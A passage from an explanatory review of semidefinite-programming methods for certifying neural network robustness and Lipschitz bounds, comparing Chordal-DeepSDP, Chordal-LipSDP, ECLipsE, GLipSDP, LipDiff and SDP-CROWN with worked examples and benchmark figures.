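The 2022 version called Chordal-DeepSDP-2 equivalent to DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP. It argued that wherever Z(γ) has a zero, each block must have one too. But the second and third blocks both contain the neurons in V₃ and V_K, so an entry linking a neuron in V₃ to one in V_K could be 5 in one block and −5 in the other and still add up to zero. In the January 2024 version, Xue, Lindemann and Alur prove only that a solution of Chordal-DeepSDP-2 is also a solution of Chordal-DeepSDP, and they conjecture the converse. The proven direction is enough to guarantee that any specification Chordal-DeepSDP-2 proves is true, but it is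 still uncertain whether Chordal-DeepSDP-2 can miss a proof that DeepSDP would find.

It cannot for gain limits, because their matrices split into blocks of the form V_k ∪ V_(k+1) ∪ {constant}, each of which fits inside a block of Chordal-DeepSDP-2. The converse is harder with a product of inputs and outputs, because the second split removes most of the added edges and restores the ring pattern. A matrix with that pattern can have the required eigenvalues and still not split, as the square in the first section showed. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to use a special property of the matrices that networks produce.

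### From random networks to the cart-pole

The paper first appeared in June 2022 as *Parametric Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*. The parameter was β, the coupling width that the Lipschitz paper calls τ. The January 2024 version drops both β and the word "Parametric" and requires T to be diagonal. *Automatica* published the paper in 2024 as article 111487 in volume 161, according to Xue's curriculum vitae (2024).

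The 2022 experiments used ReLU networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs, layers of 10 or 20 neurons and between 5 and 50 hidden layers. The inputs came from a box extending 0.5 in each direction from (1, 1). The task was to find a small ellipse that provably contains every output. For the accuracy tests, Xue, Lindemann and Alur first ran 100,000 sampled inputs through each network to fix the ellipse's centre and shape, then used the program to minimise its size.

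Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was consistently the fastest of the three programs, especially on deep networks. As β rose from 0 to 7, DeepSDP slowed sharply, while the two decomposed programs slowed more gradually. At β = 0, the only setting kept in the later version, DeepSDP was competitive and splitting helped least.

The ellipses also became tighter as β increased. In the Lipschitz paper, a similar improvement was no evidence of accuracy, because coupled constraints can be false for changes between two runs. DeepSDP uses values from one run, and for these the coupled constraint is true, by the correct lemma in the 2019 LipSDP paper:

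(yᵢ − yⱼ)((uᵢ − uⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The two-neuron network with zero biases shows how this can help. Both neurons receive the same input, so the constraint forces their outputs to be equal, and the program can certify the correct gain of 0. The counterexample by Pauli and colleagues therefore does not invalidate the tighter ellipses of 2022. Requiring a diagonal T is safe here, but it makes DeepSDP less accurate than it could be.

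The paper can also tighten the result by adding constraints to DeepSDP that keep each neuron's value in an interval known to contain it for all inputs in X. These intervals take little compute to find beforehand, and in the 2022 version Xue, Lindemann and Alur computed them with a library called LiRPA. The added constraints involve at most two neighbouring layers and the constant, so they leave the sparsity pattern unchanged and all the splits still work.

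For the 2024 version, Xue and his coauthors tested Cart10 and Cart40, two networks that had learned cart-pole dynamics, and unrolled them for up to 30 steps. These are a better test than networks with random weights, because a user might want a guarantee about them. The certified L2 gains, meaning the smallest κ the program could prove, ranged from 2.616 to 2.795. Adding constraints cannot raise the certified gain, because the solver can give them zero weight. The highest value is less than 7 per cent above the lowest, so the choice of constraints made a modest difference to these results.

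### How much faster the split programs are

Some of the cart-pole runs failed for lack of memory. Among those that finished, the speed comparison depends heavily on whether the solver is given DeepSDP itself or its dual, a second optimisation problem that normally has the same optimal value. Solving the dual often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster, as it had for LipSDP. DeepSDP solved this way was faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the long Cart40 runs, and faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on shallow networks.

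The likely reason is the solver's input format. DeepSDP's constraint applies to an expression, Z(γ), but some solvers accept eigenvalue constraints only on matrices that are themselves unknowns. The modelling software then has to create a new unknown matrix and set it equal to the expression, entry by entry. For the three-step Cart40, this takes 117,855 equations. The dual needs only one equation for each weight in γ, or a few per neuron. The *Dualization* tutorial for JuMP, the modelling package the authors used, describes this overhead and shows how to avoid it with a one-line code change.

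JuMP's documentation lists MOSEK among the solvers that expect matrix unknowns. The experiments used MOSEK 9.3. Version 10 accepts both formats, according to JuMP, so the factor of ten may not carry over to newer software.

Dualising did not noticeably help the decomposed programs. Xue, Lindemann and Alur suspect the reason is the equations that tie together the programs' blocks, which are already matrix unknowns. Long networks have a great many of these equations. For thirty steps of Cart40, DeepSDP has a matrix with 4,805 rows, which Chordal-DeepSDP splits into 119 blocks. If the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, this should reduce it by a factor of about 530. But the blocks contain about 875,000 unknown entries, and about 483,000 equations connect them to Z(γ). All 119 blocks share the entries for the last hidden layer and the constant, so the solver has to divide each of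 those entries among all the blocks.

According to the paper's abstract, both decomposed programs have a computational advantage over DeepSDP. The evidence supports an advantage over the dual form only for Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on deep networks, and anyone using the same software can obtain the dual form with almost no extra effort. Chordal-DeepSDP is mainly useful as a step towards Chordal-DeepSDP-2.

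Neither program helps with wide layers, as the authors acknowledge. Each split separates layers but never divides one, so the largest block always contains at least two full layers, and three in a network with several hidden layers. With 1,000 neurons per layer, a three-layer block would have 3,001 rows regardless of the network's depth, far beyond the practical limit that Zheng and colleagues give. A network with only two hidden layers has a single clique, so the paper's scheme does not split it.

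## Where the method stands among robustness guarantees

The most common use of a Lipschitz bound is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. A tighter bound proves this for larger changes, so a method's value depends on both its running time and how tight its bounds are.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a safe radius

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Let the margin m be the gap between the top two scores at an input x. If the input changes by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between two scores is the inner product of that vector with one that has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose length is √2. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and the answer stays the same as long as

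‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

With a margin of 2 and a bound of 10, the safe radius is 0.14. Halving the bound to 5 doubles the radius to 0.28.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, applied this formula to a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained to be robust. Its norm product is 236, so an image with a margin of 2 gets a safe radius of only 0.006. Their semidefinite method gives a bound of 60 for inputs within distance ½ of the image, which raises the radius to 0.024.

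### Global and local bounds

The bound of 60 is local, meaning it holds only for pairs of inputs inside a stated region. LipSDP and Chordal-LipSDP compute global bounds, which hold for all pairs of inputs. A local bound can be much smaller than a global one. The two-neuron tanh network from the first section has a global constant of about 0.93, but its slope never exceeds 0.13 within 0.1 of x = 0.

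Xu and Sivaranjani exploit this by narrowing each neuron's slope interval. They compute the range of inputs the neuron can receive from the region, then the range of slopes its activation has over those inputs. In the tanh example, the inputs of both neurons stay between 0.9 and 1.1 in absolute value, where the slope of tanh lies between 0.36 and 0.49. The network's slope is the difference between the two neurons' slopes, so it is at most 0.13. This calculation needs the biases, which LipSDP ignores. With ReLU, a neuron whose input cannot change sign in the region is exactly linear there, and the method can merge a whole layer of such neurons into the next.

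A smaller region gives a smaller bound, but the certificate holds only within that region. For one digit image, the bound fell from 60 at radius ½ to 47 at 1/32 and 35 at 1/64. With a margin of 2, the ball of radius 1/32 certifies a radius of 0.030. The formula gives 0.040 for the ball of radius 1/64, but the certificate is limited to the ball's own radius of 0.016. The best certified radius here is therefore about 0.030, five times what the norm product gives. Xu and Sivaranjani found an average improvement of 6.14 times across the images they sampled.

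DeepSDP verifies one specification on one input set, which is a narrower task than computing either kind of bound. With a global bound, one can compute a safe radius for any new image from its margin alone, while a verifier has to solve a new problem for each image. But the verifier can use the biases, the exact input set and the particular pair of classes, so it can often prove more about that image.

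### Solving the constraint one layer at a time

Several later methods attack the same cost as Chordal-LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, eliminate the layers of LipSDP's matrix in order. Number the weight matrices W₁ to W_l, and let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of constraint weights for hidden layer i, a rescaled part of T. Starting from M₀ = I, they compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

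If every Mᵢ is positive definite, the network has the valid bound

L² ≤ σ_max(W_l M_(l−1)⁻¹ W_lᵀ),

where σ_max is the largest singular value. Up to this point nothing is lost, because the recursion is only block Gaussian elimination, the same tool that proves the chordal decomposition theorem.

The loss comes from how ECLipsE chooses the weights. Chordal-LipSDP optimises the weights of all layers together. ECLipsE fixes Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that looks only one weight matrix ahead, and never revises it. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast uses one number per layer, Λᵢ = λᵢI, and a formula for λᵢ that ignores the next matrix altogether:

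λᵢ = 2 / σ_max(WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ).

For the two-neuron network, the recursion with equal weights λ gives L² ≤ 2/λ, and M₁ is positive definite for any λ between 0 and 2. ECLipsE chooses λ as close to 2 as possible and reaches LipSDP's bound of 1. The two bounds always agree when there is only one hidden layer. ECLipsE-Fast sets λ = 1 and gets √2, or about 1.41, which is tighter than the norm product of 2.

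In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) noticed that this formula is one of many valid choices. One of their bounds multiplies λᵢ by a constant c between 0 and 2 that users can tune. On the two-neuron network the bound becomes √(2/c), so c = 1.3 gives 1.24 and values near 2 give almost 1. Another bound replaces the singular value with sums of absolute values along the rows of the matrix, which take less computation. None of these bounds needs a semidefinite solver.

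In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks with 2 to 100 layers of 20 to 100 neurons, running them on a laptop. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP took 789 seconds and ECLipsE took 36, and both gave a bound of 0.276. ECLipsE-Fast took 0.07 seconds and gave a bound of 0.310, compared with a norm product of 0.346. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP gave no result within the 15-minute limit, while ECLipsE gave a bound of 57.7 in about three minutes and ECLipsE-Fast gave 74.6 in 0.19 seconds. Syed and Hu's row-sum bound lowered the 74.6 to 67.6, closing about 40 per cent of the gap to ECLipsE. On digit classifiers with three layers, their best bound was 3 to 8 per cent below that of ECLipsE-Fast.

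### How Chordal-LipSDP compares

Xu and Sivaranjani left Chordal-LipSDP out of their 2024 tests, explaining in a footnote that only its τ = 0 case is valid. This is a weak reason, since that case computes the same bound as the diagonal LipSDP they did test, and usually does so faster on deep networks. Their speedups of up to several thousand times are therefore relative to the unsplit program. Syed and Hu did not time Chordal-LipSDP either, and the benchmarks in the 2025 ECLipsE-Gen-Local paper omit it.

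The closest substitute is GLipSDP, which Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) present in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. They treat a network as a system that evolves over time, with one layer per time step. Each layer k has an unknown matrix Xₖ, and the quadratic form ΔᵀXₖΔ is an upper bound on the squared change in the output that a change Δ at that layer can cause. One small LMI per layer ensures that this bound never increases from one layer to the next. They remark that, for fully connected networks, these constraints correspond to the chordal decomposition of LipSDP. The matrices Xₖ have the same role as the shared entries that Chordal-LipSDP divides between neighbouring blocks.

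GLipSDP was among the benchmarks for ECLipsE-Gen-Local, so those results give an indirect comparison. The times are only a rough guide because the software and the exact form of the program differ from Xue's. On 20 small networks, GLipSDP and LipSDP gave identical bounds to three decimal places. With 60 neurons per layer, GLipSDP was slower than LipSDP at 5 layers (24 seconds against 4), about equal at 20, and faster at 25 (339 seconds against 417). Chordal-LipSDP showed the same dependence on depth.

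The largest network that GLipSDP handled within the one-hour limit had 70 layers of 60 neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani report these results for it:

| Method | Bound | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 7.4 × 10¹³ | – |
| GLipSDP | 201 | 563 |
| LipSDP on pieces of 10 layers | 1,760 | 173 |
| ECLipsE | 9,118 | 164 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 0.13 |
| LipDiff | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1,897 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate variant | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, within distance 1 of one point | 131 |

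Optimising all the weights together clearly matters here, since ECLipsE's bound is 45 times GLipSDP's. In the two-stage comparison from the 2024 tests, ECLipsE stayed within about 1 per cent of LipSDP. But on those networks even LipSDP's bound was seldom less than half the norm product, so choosing the weights greedily could loosen the bound only a little. An exact split such as Chordal-LipSDP is therefore still worth the extra computation when the network is deep and narrow and the bound has to be tight. It is less practical for wide networks. Every GLipSDP run with 80 or more neurons per layer took over an hour, whereas ECLipsE handled 70 layers of 120 neurons in 13 minutes.

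The last row of the table is a local bound, so it is not comparable with the others. The random network happens to be almost flat around the chosen point. Xu and Sivaranjani report local bounds more than 10⁹ times smaller than LipSDP's, but the gap is mostly due to comparing local bounds with global ones. On a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons that was not flat around the chosen point, the local method gave 1,902, which is worse than the global bound of 1,086 from LipSDP on pieces of the network.

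The local bound can change enormously with the size of the region. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, it was about 85,000 at radius 1/5 and 0.009 at radius 1/25. No valid bound can be lower than the slope at the centre, which was 0.0015.

*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LipDiff, which turns the semidefinite program into the minimisation of a function involving a matrix's largest eigenvalue. First-order methods, which need only gradients, can then replace the standard solver and use much less memory. The aim was to handle networks of the size used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. LipDiff's bound in the table is useless because it is far above the norm product, but that result comes from the developers of a competing method. It may understate what LipDiff can do, since first-order methods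 approach their optimum gradually and depend on tuning.

### Wider layers and other architectures

Chordal-LipSDP never divides a layer, which is a serious limit for image networks. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) shows how to divide convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. The method cuts the final image-shaped layer into tiles, traces which earlier neurons feed each tile, and bounds the resulting small networks separately. It loses some accuracy because the tiles' input regions overlap and it combines their bounds conservatively. On a network with five convolutional layers trained on colour photographs, the method took 445 seconds and lowered the bound from 3.7 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁶. The paper cites Chordal-LipSDP but does not test against it.

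GLipSDP covers convolutional, pooling and residual layers, where a residual layer adds a block's input to its output. For an 18-layer residual network, it gave a Lipschitz bound of 7,265 in 59 seconds, while the product of the layers' norms was 443,500. It ran out of memory on the two largest convolutional networks, so Pauli and her co-authors had to split them into pieces.

Other researchers have used the chordal idea in their own methods. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) cites Xue's paper and uses chordal and layer-by-layer techniques in its implementation to speed up semidefinite programs for activations that LipSDP does not cover.

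Xue's theorems concern feedforward networks that use the same slope-restricted activation throughout. The single-activation requirement is easy to relax when T is diagonal, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local already allows a different slope interval for every neuron. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to handle because their attention layers replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, using weights that depend on products of the items.

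A small example shows why attention has no global Lipschitz bound. Take three items with the values 0, s and −s, and let the attention weights for the first item be proportional to the exponential of its product with each item. The first output is then 0, and its slope with respect to the first item is (2s² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as s increases. The slope is 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. Extending the method to attention would need a bounded input region and new quadratic constraints that hold within it. Residual connections and normalisation layers would also change the sparsity pattern or need their own constraints. Xu and Sivaranjani name convolutional and residual networks as the natural next step for their method, because the method relies only on linear maps and slope-restricted activations.

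### Verification by bound propagation

Bound propagation is the main alternative to semidefinite programming for verifying specifications. It encloses each activation between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear bounds through the network. The computation required is closer to running the network than to solving a semidefinite program. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with splitting hard cases into easier ones. It won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024.

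Treating neurons separately can make these bounds loose. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons receive inputs u₁, …, u₁₀₀ whose combined Euclidean length is at most 1. The sum of their outputs is at most 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input alone can range from −1 to 1, and the best line above ReLU on that interval is (u + 1)/2. Since the inputs sum to at most 10, adding 100 of these lines gives a limit of 55. A joint bound uses the fact that ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2. The absolute values also sum to at most 10, so the sum of the outputs is at most (u₁ + … + u₁₀₀ + 10)/2, which gives a limit of exactly 10.

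*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds joint bounds of this kind into bound propagation. It derives them from a semidefinite relaxation and adds only one parameter per layer, so it never has to solve a large SDP. The researchers prove that the joint bound can be tighter by a factor of up to √n for n neurons, and they tested the method on networks with up to 65,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN keeps only the part of the semidefinite program that captures how neurons vary together, and it has scaled much further on wide networks than Chordal-DeepSDP, which reduces the computation needed to solve the full program.

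### Xue's later work

Xue's later guarantees use different methods. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), Xue, Alur and Eric Wong study explanations that name the input features behind a prediction, and prove that revealing a limited number of further features will not change the predicted class. They run the classifier on random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability p, and average the outputs. Revealing one more feature affects only the runs that keep it, so each averaged score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at most p. This Lipschitz bound comes from the averaging, so it holds for any classifier, including a transformer. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) models rule-following in language models as logical inference, and proves that small transformers can follow such rules and that crafted prompts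 can still make them fail. These results concern a theoretical model of transformers, so they do not certify any particular trained network.
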